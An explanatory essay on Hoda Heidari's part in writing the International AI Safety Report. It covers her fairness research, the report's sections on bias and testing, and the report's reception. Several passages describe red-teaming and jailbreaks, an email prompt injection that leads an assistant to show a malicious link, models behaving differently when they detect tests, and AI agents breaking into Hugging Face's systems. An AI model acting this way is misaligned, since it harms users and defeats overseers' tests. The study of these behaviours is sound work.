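# Hoda Heidari's part in writing the International AI Safety Report

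## Who Hoda Heidari is and how the report was written

Hoda Heidari is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. She studies whether AI systems treat people fairly, who is accountable when they don't and, in recent years, how to test them. She helped write the first International AI Safety Report, which surveys the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what harm it may cause and what technical methods exist to limit that harm. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project. The interim report came out in May 2024 and the full report in January 2025. Both list Heidari among the writers, with their employers but not the sections they worked on, so identifying her contribution requires other evidence.

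### Her research

Heidari is an assistant professor whose post, in ethics and computational technologies, carries the name of the law firm K&L Gates, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Hoda Heidari*. She splits her post between the Machine Learning Department and the Institute for Software, Systems, and Society. According to an older biography, the University of Illinois' *Hoda Heidari*, she earned a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania, spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow at ETH Zurich, and then took a postdoctoral post at Cornell. In Zurich she worked with Andreas Krause, who later served as a senior adviser to both editions of the safety report.

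Much of her earlier work concerns bias, which means unjustified favour or disfavour towards people because of their characteristics. For example, a lending model is biased if it turns down creditworthy applicants of one ethnic group more often than equally creditworthy applicants of another. Researchers can measure bias by checking for group fairness, which means that some statistic, such as an error rate, is equal across groups of people, or for individual fairness, which means that similar individuals are treated similarly.

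These two standards can conflict, and Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) measured the conflict in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*. They gave each person a benefit score (2 for someone the model wrongly accepts, 1 for someone it judges correctly, 0 for someone it wrongly rejects) and applied the indices that economists use for income inequality. These indices can be split into inequality between groups and inequality within them. They showed that reducing only the inequality between groups can increase the inequality within them enough to raise the total.

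Two other papers, both with Krause, draw on moral philosophy. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), Heidari, Ferrari, Gummadi and colleagues asked how a risk-averse person would rate a decision rule without knowing whose place in society she would occupy. They turned the answer into a welfare measure that developers can impose as a constraint while training a model. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding Fair ML through Economic Models of Equality of Opportunity* (2019), Heidari, Loi, Gummadi and colleagues argued that choosing any statistical definition of fairness means choosing a moral assumption about which differences between people may justly affect their outcomes.

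From 2021 she led a public policy project funded by the US National Science Foundation and Amazon. According to the announcement, reproduced in ExpertFile's *Hoda Heidari*, the team would turn policymakers' fairness goals into measures that a computer can calculate, for systems in education, criminal justice, and health and human services.

A more recent biography, West Virginia University's *Hoda Heidari*, says her focus has since moved to the "Evaluation of Risks and Benefits of General-purpose AI". An evaluation is any systematic test of what an AI system can do or what harm it may cause. Evaluations are often benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks on which researchers score different systems. The full report uses one called GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Red-teaming means having people or programs attack a system to find its faults, for example by trying to get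 a chatbot to give instructions it should refuse. Heidari co-wrote a paper about red-teaming in 2024. An audit is a structured examination of a system, its data or its development, ideally carried out by outsiders.

### The mandate

The safety report originated at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Governments there agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. The UK commissioned Bengio as chair and agreed to provide a secretariat. The scientists were to summarise existing research, not produce new material, and to make no policy or regulatory recommendations. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the UN's climate panel,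 the IPCC, as the inspiration.

The report's title changed several times. IndiaAI, an Indian government site, reported that the "State of the Science" report had become the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. The interim edition's title is worded slightly differently, and only the full report has the present name on its cover.

The UK government followed with detailed rules on 1 February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a statement of principles and procedures. It repeats the ban on policy recommendations and requires writers to state where experts agree, where they disagree and why. A writer could therefore explain what an audit can and cannot find, but could not urge governments to require one. The first publication was expected in the second quarter of 2024 and the second in the fourth. The first came out on time for the AI Seoul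 Summit in May, but the second was delayed until late January 2025, just before the AI Action Summit in Paris.

The interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), uses a new label for its subject, general-purpose AI, which means AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A model counts if it can do this or if developers can adapt it to do so. A system, such as the ChatGPT app, counts if it contains such a model. The definition includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because it does many different tasks within one domain. The definition does not require artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that would match people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

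The International AI Safety Report does not assess narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones. The writers did draw on evidence about narrow systems where it helped, and they mention biased hiring decisions as one of the harms such systems can cause. This scope was a real change for Heidari, because the lending, sentencing and welfare tools at the centre of the fairness literature are mostly narrow.

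### Who did what

Under the UK government's rules, Bengio had the final say on the report's scope, who joined the writing group, and the content, including the wording of the final version. He appointed the writers and senior advisers to guide them. Sören Mindermann, of Bengio's institute Mila, was scientific lead (listed as "scientific coordinator" in the interim report), and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was lead writer.

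Governments and international bodies nominated the members of the Expert Advisory Panel. The members were to meet at least twice and comment on drafts, but they could not overrule the chair. The secretariat, at the UK's AI Safety Institute, handled recruitment, collected the panel's comments and coordinated the resulting edits.

The contributor lists of the interim report and of the full report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), give these numbers:

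| Role | Interim report, May 2024 | Full report, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 |
| Scientific lead | 1 | 1 |
| Lead writer | 1 | 1 |
| Other writers | 15 | 28 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 33 |
| Official total | 75 | 96 |

The 2025 column adds up to the official 96. The 2024 column comes to 76, one more than the official figure, perhaps because whoever did the counting left out the scientific coordinator. (The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page that accompanied publication, gives a round 100 for the full report.)

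Heidari is one of the 15 and one of the 28. All 15 came back, so we can't infer much about her in particular from her return. One of the 13 newcomers, Emma Strubell, is also at Carnegie Mellon.

Outsiders also read the full report before publication. Its acknowledgements list 19 civil society reviewers, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND and the Royal Society, and 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, whose products fall within the report's scope. The UK government states that neither industry nor government influenced the content, and that the chair and the writers considered all feedback and included it where needed.

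Taken literally, the first half of that is too strong, because comments from a government's nominee did change the text. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the panel, told Silicon Republic (*‘The stakes are high’*) that Ireland had objected to how earlier drafts dealt with human rights, and that "the team in the UK" addressed the point in later versions. The rules do guarantee that the chair decided which comments to accept.

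Seoighe also said that Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist in Dublin, became part of the "core writing group". The full report lists her as a senior adviser. Either he was speaking loosely or some advisers did a good deal of writing. If they did, the list of 28 leaves out some of the people who drafted the report.

### Who wrote which section

The lists don't show who wrote which section, but employers have published this for a few writers. The MIT Media Lab's *International AI Safety Report*, a notice on the laboratory's website, credits Tobin South with leading the sections on privacy risks and privacy protection methods, and Shayne Longpre with leading the section on copyright. At Princeton, Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, reported that Sayash Kapoor led the section on open models, whose parameters are released for others to download and run. Universities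 publish such notices to promote their people, so "led" may overstate someone's role. But the notices are unlikely to be wrong about the subject each person worked on, and all of these sections appear in the report's table of contents.

Chinasa Okolo, then at the Brookings Institution, wrote in *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* (2024) that for the interim report she contributed an analysis of the underrepresentation of non-Western languages and cultures and "analyzed various aspects of bias in AI". Her account matters here because it puts her on record as having worked on bias, the topic that a reader who knew Heidari's papers would first expect Heidari to have covered.

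Heidari may still have contributed to the passages on bias. The interim report treats bias as a risk in one section and as a technical problem to reduce in another, and Okolo does not say that she wrote either alone. Sections could have more than one author, as the University of Cambridge has confirmed for one section of the 2026 edition. But it would be a mistake to credit Heidari with the passages on bias just because they fit her publications.

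The only record of Heidari's part is a listing on *Public Policy Reports*, a page of Carnegie Mellon University's Block Center, which names her as the centre's contributor to the January 2025 report but gives no section. The omission means little, because the page gives only contributors' names for every publication. The MIT and Princeton notices cover just three of the 28 writers, so it is not unusual for a writer's section to be unknown. Neither of Heidari's two recent biographies mentions the safety report. The West Virginia biography is partly in the first person ("my work", "I co-chair"), which suggests that she supplied it herself and did not think the report needed mentioning.

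### The disclaimer

Both editions open with the same disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of the chair, of the governments that supported it, or of "any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups". This disclaimer reflects how the report was written, whereas publishers often print similar ones as a formality.

A writer's draft went to the lead writer, the scientific lead and the chair, to a panel from some thirty countries and, in the second edition, to more than thirty outside organisations. Bengio could change any word of it. The writers' task was to synthesise the literature, so a writer doing it well would sometimes have had to describe fairly a position she rejects. In the interim report, the contributors write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but do not say who held which view.

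The UK government's rules allowed panel members who still disagreed over the near-final version to have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules contain no such provision for writers, who receive only "shared credit" as contributors. The texts published in May 2024 and January 2025 therefore would not show whether Heidari disagreed with any sentence in them.

Knowing which section Heidari wrote would not be enough to attribute its opinions to her with confidence. In his section, as Ali describes it, Kapoor argues for judging open models by their marginal risk, the danger they add to what existing technology already makes possible. Readers can confidently attribute that opinion to him because he also defended it in his own name, in an interview and in an article he co-wrote for *Science*.

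## The full report of January 2025 on bias and testing

The full *International AI Safety Report* covers bias and testing, the two subjects closest to Heidari's research, but arranges them differently from the interim report of May 2024. The interim report had two sections on bias. The full report drops the one on technical methods and keeps the one on risks, which runs to eight pages (section 2.2.2). The assessment of AI systems, which had its own chapter in the interim report, now takes up ten pages of the chapter on managing risk (section 3.3).

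### What moved and what was new

The writers kept a discussion of fairness methods but put it in the section on bias, where it takes up about five paragraphs, so the problem and the attempted remedies appear together. The risk management chapter has a section on technical methods for privacy but none on reducing bias.

In section 3.3, where assessment is now covered, assessing a risk means estimating how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. This is harder than testing a model, because a benchmark score gives neither estimate. Suppose a chatbot gives toxic replies to 3% of a fixed set of prompts. Its developer still doesn't know how often real users will send such prompts, or what harm the replies will do. Much of the section's criticism of current testing is about this gap between test scores and risk.

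The writers also added research from after May 2024. They cite studies of bias showing that language models respond differently to African American Vernacular English than to Standard American English, show gender bias in Hindi, and portray some social groups as less varied than others. They also cite a joint evaluation by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and new work on benchmark contamination. A benchmark is contaminated when a model has seen the test questions during training, so its score partly measures memory.

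### The section on bias

The section treats favouring certain worldviews as bias, as well as favouring certain groups of people, so it covers political slant alongside race, gender, age and disability.

One of their examples for race and gender is image generation. *Investigating Gender and Racial Biases in DALL-E Mini Images* (Cheong et al., 2024) found that the model exaggerated stereotypes such as male pilots and female hairdressers. It also drew too many white people in every domain except a few occupations, such as pastor and rapper.

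Age has had less attention. Nielsen and Woemmel's *Invisible Inequities* (2024) found that papers at a leading fairness conference in 2023 were twice as likely to deal with race and gender as with age. Yet when users give no age, image generators mostly draw adults between 18 and 40. On disability, the report notes that most sign-language datasets cover American Sign Language, which limits how well chatbots can transcribe others, such as Arabic Sign Language.

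Walker and Timoneda (2024), in *Identifying the Sources of Ideological Bias in GPT Models Through Linguistic Variation in Output*, compared the political leaning of the same system's output in different languages. The output was more conservative in languages often associated with conservative societies and more liberal in those associated with progressive ones. So a single test in English can't establish a system's political leaning.

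People who belong to more than one disadvantaged group may face compounded bias, but the biases don't simply add up. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan found that models screening CVs often favoured white women's names over Black women's, but that Black men's names did worst in some cases. The writers call the evidence on compounding "nascent and inconclusive".

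The section seldom gives the size of these effects. A policymaker learns that CV-screening models favor some names, but not how often or by how much, and so can't compare the models with human recruiters.

The section is more useful on causes. A table traces bias through the stages of building a system, from collecting data to learning from users' feedback. For example, people who label the data may mark the way poorer people speak as unprofessional. The table also lists a counterintuitive cause, leaving age or gender out of a healthcare model, which may then predict badly for the groups concerned. Bias also gets into the tests. The section criticises MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge, for centring on the United States and containing trivial and erroneous questions.

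Developers can try to reduce bias by balancing the training data across groups, changing the training process, or correcting the model's outputs afterwards. Many companies combine these methods because each has limits, and the International AI Safety Report concludes that none is reliable. Some methods introduce new bias. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, so a narrow group of raters can pass on its own preferences.

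It is also hard to know when to stop correcting for bias. Some diseases are more common in some populations, and a medical model should reflect that. The report says it remains unclear how to separate such differences from data that perpetuates bias, or what a measurable end state would look like. It gives the example of Google's Gemini, which produced images of women of colour as US senators in the 1800s and of ethnically diverse German soldiers in the Second World War, possibly because its developers had tried to ensure diversity without foreseeing historical prompts.

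The section is inconsistent about how severe the trade-offs involving fairness are. The summary box at the start says policymakers must weigh "fundamental trade-offs" between fairness, accuracy and privacy. The body describes the mathematical result that some definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, but it also cites studies in which developers met several definitions to a large extent, and evidence that reducing bias often reduces accuracy only slightly. A policymaker who reads only the box will get a gloomier picture than the evidence in the body supports.

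The writers say researchers know little about compounded bias in categories such as tribe and caste, about tests suited to non-Western settings, or about whether politically slanted systems change people's opinions overall. They also say it is unclear how well the newest methods of reducing bias work outside the laboratory.

### The section on testing

Section 3.3 begins with deciding what to test for. "Misinformation" is too vague to measure, but evaluators can test whether a chatbot invents a polling station when a voter asks where to go. To choose well among such specific failures, evaluators need to know how people use the system, so the writers recommend involving users and affected communities. One method is the crowd audit, in which everyday users look for harms together.

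The writers then divide testing into four layers, citing a plan from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology:

1. Model testing, usually with benchmarks.
2. Red-teaming.
3. Field testing, which examines a system under real conditions of use.
4. Long-term impact assessment, which follows its effects on people and society.

They judge each method by whether it measures what it is meant to (validity), whether it gives the same result when repeated (reliability), and whether evaluators have the resources to carry it out (practicality).

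Benchmarks do badly on the first of these. The Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, for instance, scores models on 16 scenarios with seven metrics, including fairness and bias. But turning such scores into a quantity of risk requires strong assumptions about how people will use the model. A model can pass the bar exam and still write poor legal briefs. Developers can often raise a score without reducing the underlying risk, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result.

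The writers finished the report on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI shared early results for its o3 model, which beat many human experts on some of the hardest tests. Bengio added a note admitting that until recently he had thought a breakthrough on one of them, a test of abstract reasoning, was out of reach. He also warned that there was no public information about o3's real-world abilities.

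Red-teaming finds a wider range of problems because attackers adapt to the system they are testing. Automated attacks can try thousands of variations, while people in long conversations catch faults that automation misses. But a red team that finds nothing hasn't shown that the system is safe. As evidence, the International AI Safety Report cites jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse) that developers at first failed to detect. Results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get and how many rounds of attack they make.

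Field testing includes "human uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. If the task is a cyberattack, the difference shows how much the system helps an attacker. The writers suggest borrowing from drug trials, where researchers test under increasingly realistic conditions before a drug reaches the market. The main obstacle to studying long-term effects is working out which ones AI caused, since many other things also affect a labour market.

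Audits get less space. The writers define an audit narrowly, as a formal review of whether an organisation complies with standards, policies and procedures. They also say clear standards for assessing AI risks are missing. An auditor in this sense therefore has little to check a company against.

Outside evaluators also lack access. Some companies have given them only a few days with a new model before release. Many evaluators can see only a model's inputs and outputs, which makes it hard to attack the model effectively or study how it works. To find out whether a model contains dangerous knowledge, they need a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, which companies only sometimes provide. The International AI Safety Report describes several proposals, including legal "safe harbours" that protect independent researchers from prosecution and bans, and secured environments where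 auditors can study a model but can't leak it.

Because the mandate ruled out policy recommendations, they present these as other scholars' ideas. They come close to making a recommendation once, when they call companies' internal assessments "essential for safety but insufficient for proper oversight".

They think even all four layers together are not enough. Researchers have not established how valid and reliable each layer is, and don't know how to combine the results into one judgement. Developers also tend to build first and test afterwards, whereas engineers in other safety-critical industries analyse hazards before they finish a design.

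### Where the report cites Heidari

The full report cites at least two of Heidari's papers, both in section 3.3. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), supports the claim that companies' red-teaming practices differ in who does the attacking, with what resources, and what decisions follow.

The section's only table, also from this paper, lists 13 questions for people who organise red-teaming. Before the exercise, they should ask what threat they want to imitate and what would count as success. During it, they should ask what access the attackers have, and afterwards, what they will report and how they will fix the faults. The section's writers left out the paper's sharpest argument, that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

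The second is *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML* (2023), by Feffer, Skirpan, Lipton and Heidari. The writers cite it and two other works when they say that machine-learning researchers have been trying to involve more people in their work. They cite it alone when they add that doing this well requires sensitivity to several criteria, such as respect for the participants.

The section on bias cites none of her fairness papers with Speicher, Krause and others, even where the writers discuss conflicts between definitions of fairness. Heidari made her name in that field, so the absence is striking and suggests that she had more to do with the section on testing. The evidence is weak, however, because Section 3.3 also cites work by at least eight other members of the writing group, among them Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Deborah Raji, and they can't all have written it. The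 table is a better clue than the citations, but any writer who knew the paper could have chosen it.

### The claims about testing since publication

Later work has mostly supported the section's doubts. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, published the same month as the full report, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on more than 80 operations their team at Microsoft had carried out by October 2024. They argue that benchmarks can't replace red-teaming, because benchmarks measure harms that people have already defined, and a model with new abilities may cause new ones.

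In one operation, the team connected a language model to software that converts speech to text and back, and showed that the combination could run a phone scam by itself. In another, a model that usually refused harmful requests in text often complied when the team placed the same kind of instructions on an image. Such cases show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also show what AI testers can learn from cybersecurity, where red-teaming has a longer history. For each attack, they record the attacker, the steps taken, the weakness that makes the attack possible and the resulting damage. For example, a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to someone who uses an AI assistant to summarise their messages. The assistant follows them as if they were its own orders and shows the user a malicious link. A team that tested only the underlying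 language model could miss this, because the danger comes from connecting the model to an inbox.

Heidari took up the same subject in July 2025, in a joint technical report on what AI red-teaming can learn from cybersecurity. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (September 2025), which cites her earlier work with Feffer, treats AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of cybersecurity red-teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), by other researchers, also describes a "critical disconnect" between established cybersecurity practice and the way people now attack AI systems. It proposes not only transferring techniques but also bringing managers, lawyers and risk teams into the exercise.

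Some of the practical questions in the 2025 table are still open. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, lists unclear procedures and limited collaboration between specialists, automated tools and users among the unresolved problems. *Reality Check* (2025) proposes joining two of the four layers by using field tests to check whether the faults a red team finds also turn up in ordinary use. Evaluators would also repeat the red-teaming periodically, since an update can reopen a fault that developers had fixed.

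The 2026 report adds a problem that the writers did not discuss in section 3.3. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves more cautiously when it detects a test can pass and then act differently with the public. In 2025 the writers traced misleading results to faults in the tests that evaluators can correct, such as wrong labels, leaked questions and unrealistic tasks. Now evaluators must also make tests hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Red-teaming is probably affected too, because many attacks look nothing like a normal request. Field testing should be affected least, but the writers said evaluators still needed better guidelines for it.

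## How the report was received and what the next edition left out

Near the end of the interim report of May 2024, the UK government printed a page of "differing views" for members of the Expert Advisory Panel who still disagreed with the text. Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member, used it. He thought the tone was too negative. The report does say that the future of AI is open, but he worried that its language made the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this would reduce its influence on policymakers.

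He wanted later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, along with the regulatory approaches that might limit the harm. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments, which examine how a system could affect people's rights before anyone builds or releases it. He called the absence of these assessments from the report a "significant omission".

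One of the panel's 32 members recorded an objection. Recording a view was optional, so the lack of other objections does not show near-unanimity. The contributors also acknowledge in their conclusion that they still disagree about the risks.

In a note printed just before Seoighe's objections, Bengio conceded more than Seoighe had asked. He wrote that, for lack of time, the interim report had left out many important issues or covered them only briefly. He wanted the next edition to be more explicit about how convincing individual studies are, given their methods. He had kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, and now invited evidence from them and from civil society. He also promised more on the environment and on the "AI divide", the unequal access to AI's benefits around the world.

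The recorded praise for the interim report isn't very independent. A post on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a popular subject, called it a "pretty good summary" of the field and about as close to an expert consensus as anyone was likely to get. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin quoted the chief scientist of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, who called it "brave and insightful", but CSIRO's Bronwyn Fox sat on the report's advisory panel.

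Critics often complain that AI safety work dwells on speculative catastrophes. Bengio stressed that the interim report covers a broad range of risks, from biased and toxic output to disinformation and loss of control. The interim report also notes that experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Together these points make a reasonable defence, but the first holds only if the report continues to cover harms like bias.

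### The full report and the Paris summit

By the time the full report came out in January 2025, Seoighe was defending the emphasis he had criticised. He told Silicon Republic that the point was to ask "what can go wrong?" He said the real disagreement was about pace, since some experts think people could lose control of AI fairly soon and others think that is decades away.

He also said that he was passing on the views of Irish AI experts, including Barry O'Sullivan, Alan Smeaton and the ethicist Susan Leavy, and that they had been particularly vocal about human rights. The Irish objection therefore came from specialists, and it is the clearest response on record from the ethics side of the field.

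Seoighe seemed satisfied with how the team in the UK had dealt with the objection. In 2024 he had asked for the report to cover human rights assessments and their role in preventing harm. In 2025 he said the Irish experts "just wanted to make sure" that the report referred to the effects on individuals and their rights. If he was describing the same objection, Ireland accepted less than he had first asked for.

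According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, policymakers at the Paris summit in February 2025 moved away from the earlier summits' focus on existential risk. US Vice President J.D. Vance told the summit that restricting AI now would unfairly favour incumbent companies and paralyse a very promising technology.

Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the report's section on open models, partly agreed with him. He told Ali that over the previous couple of years the debate had shifted from evidence towards speculation and existential risk. He thought Vance was partly reacting to the idea that making AI safer means shutting it down. But he warned that if governments openly disavow safety, companies will take more risks with their products. Kapoor was criticising the wider debate, not the report, which he considered evidence-based. He said the report was valuable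 because it showed where people with "wildly different opinions" agree, and where they disagree and more research is needed.

His example of speculation is less convincing now, though. In 2023 a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that a language model could help someone make a bioweapon. Kapoor pointed out that all the information involved was also on Wikipedia, so the model had added little danger. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second edition of the safety report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices developing such weapons. Kapoor's standard of judging a model by the danger it adds still holds, but we can no longer assume that the added danger is small.

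Neither Silicon Republic nor Ali mentions Heidari, and no published review appears to single out her part.

### The United States steps back

The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in Delhi. Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it this time, although American officials had commented on earlier versions. They gave no public reason, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's questions. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, so the decision may have had little to do with the report's content.

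The practical loss is small. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department official, sat on the advisory panel in 2024, but the United States is not among the 29 countries that Bengio and colleagues list as having nominees on the panel in 2026. American companies, including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, still reviewed the text, and researchers at American universities helped write it. Bengio's regret was about consensus, which counts for more when it includes the country where most leading developers are based.

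### Why bias dropped out

The writers' own decision to narrow the scope changed the report much more. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They note in a footnote that the 2025 edition also addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Both earlier editions listed bias as one of three kinds of malfunction, alongside unreliability and loss of control, but the 2026 edition keeps only the other two.

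Bengio gives two reasons for the narrower scope in his foreword. A careful review of the evidence is especially useful at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and a narrower report complements other efforts, such as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The writers also cite the declaration that governments issued at Bletchley Park in 2023, which identified misuse, control and cybersecurity as frontier risks. But, as they acknowledge, the declaration also recognised human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so it would have supported the old scope just as well.

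The first reason doesn't quite explain the choice, because the writers kept labour markets and added a section on human autonomy, both broad social questions. Bias also turns up in new models, as Google found with Gemini's historical images. If the writers were mainly dividing up the work with other bodies, that would better explain why they dropped bias and kept jobs, but they don't say how they chose which topics to keep. Environmental impact, which Bengio had promised in 2024 to cover in more depth, lasted one more edition.

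The second edition keeps only one of the two subjects closest to Heidari's research, testing. It lists the growing difficulty of testing models before release among the main developments of the year.

### The 2026 contributors

Heidari is not in the second edition's contributor lists. The lists include her Carnegie Mellon colleagues Atoosa Kasirzadeh, as a member of the writing group, and Vincent Conitzer, as a senior adviser. Neither the report nor any public statement explains Heidari's absence.

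This needs little explanation, because most of the original team had gone. Of the 15 people listed as writers under Daniel Privitera in May 2024, only four are in the 2026 writing group: Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper, Vasilios Mavroudis and Kwan Yee Ng. Privitera himself and Sören Mindermann had become advisers to Bengio, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl had taken over as lead writers. The departures were not confined to people who worked on fairness. Chinasa Okolo, who had worked on bias for the interim report, is missing too, but so is Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI progress.

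The second edition leaves fairness to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and Heidari is a member of that panel. The panel's *Panel Members* lists her under Iran, although she works in Pittsburgh. The UN says the 40 members serve in a personal capacity and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Their three-year term began on 12 February 2026, according to *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, a notice from the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

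There is no record that she left one project for the other, and people could work on both. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both senior advisers to the 2026 report, are also members.

However, Bengio and his colleagues were leaving bias to a panel that had not started work. The UN General Assembly had created the panel in August 2025, but it still had no members when the second edition came out on 3 February.

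### What the UN panel has published on fairness

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has published only a little so far. Its preliminary report (2026), released on 1 July, covers seven domains, none of them devoted to fairness. Bias comes up in scattered passages. The panel says in a single sentence that poorly designed or tested systems can contribute to discriminatory outcomes. Elsewhere, it describes discrimination as a rights violation that is illegal in most countries and often affects children, women and racial minorities. It also lists bias alongside deception and loss of control as an "alignment" risk, where a system's behaviour diverges from human goals and values.

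None of these passages explains how to measure bias, why definitions of fairness conflict, or how well the methods for reducing bias work. Policymakers who want that material have to go back to the 2025 safety report, which its writers have since replaced with a new edition.

The panel goes deeper on language, where the failures of group fairness are plain. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and optimise their models for a small fraction of them. By one estimate, over 1,000 of the languages that remain unserved have enough speakers online and enough data for AI systems to serve them properly. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" and, in text telling patients which intravenous drugs they had received, "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Models also produce unsafe output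 more readily in languages with little training data than in English.

The panel also answers Seoighe's 2024 request more fully here. It describes human rights impact assessments, and designing systems with rights in mind from the start, as established ways to find and reduce harm. It draws on an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities, which its authors used to develop a practical method for such assessments.

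The panel says more about testing, and its views are close to those in the 2025 report. It says that companies largely design the safety tests they must pass, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. It also says that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, not just the model, which is again the case for field testing. Heidari may well agree, but the panel states in its disclaimer that no member is expected to endorse every point, so her membership doesn't show which passages she wrote or supported.

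Like the safety report, the panel concentrates on general-purpose AI, so narrow tools for lending and sentencing are peripheral to both, and moving the topic of fairness from one to the other doesn't change that.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the panel's report for defining AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". He argues that this leaves out the people who develop and train the systems, and that official definitions have increasingly done this since 2019. This matters for bias because people choose the data and decide to release the model, and it is harder to hold them responsible if the definition leaves them out.

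Salvaggio is right about the definition, and other passages have the same problem. The panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", which leaves out the people who trained them. But it also calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable", and says that opaque systems make it harder to hold developers and the organisations using their models legally accountable. Salvaggio approves of a line in the report that traces harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. His complaint is less true of the report as a whole than of the definition.

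The panel can also publish short briefs on single topics. It chose loss of control for the first, a subject that the safety report had kept within its own scope. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief on 21 September, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was hard to ignore, but the panel and the safety report now both cover loss of control, and neither has returned to bias at length.

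Further briefs from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may cover the environment, child safety, how well governance measures work, and uses of AI in particular sectors. Fairness isn't on the list, which the panel says is not exhaustive. A brief on legal and judicial systems, one of the sectors it names, would be a natural place to discuss biased sentencing tools. Otherwise, the next opportunity to address fairness is the panel's annual report, due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.
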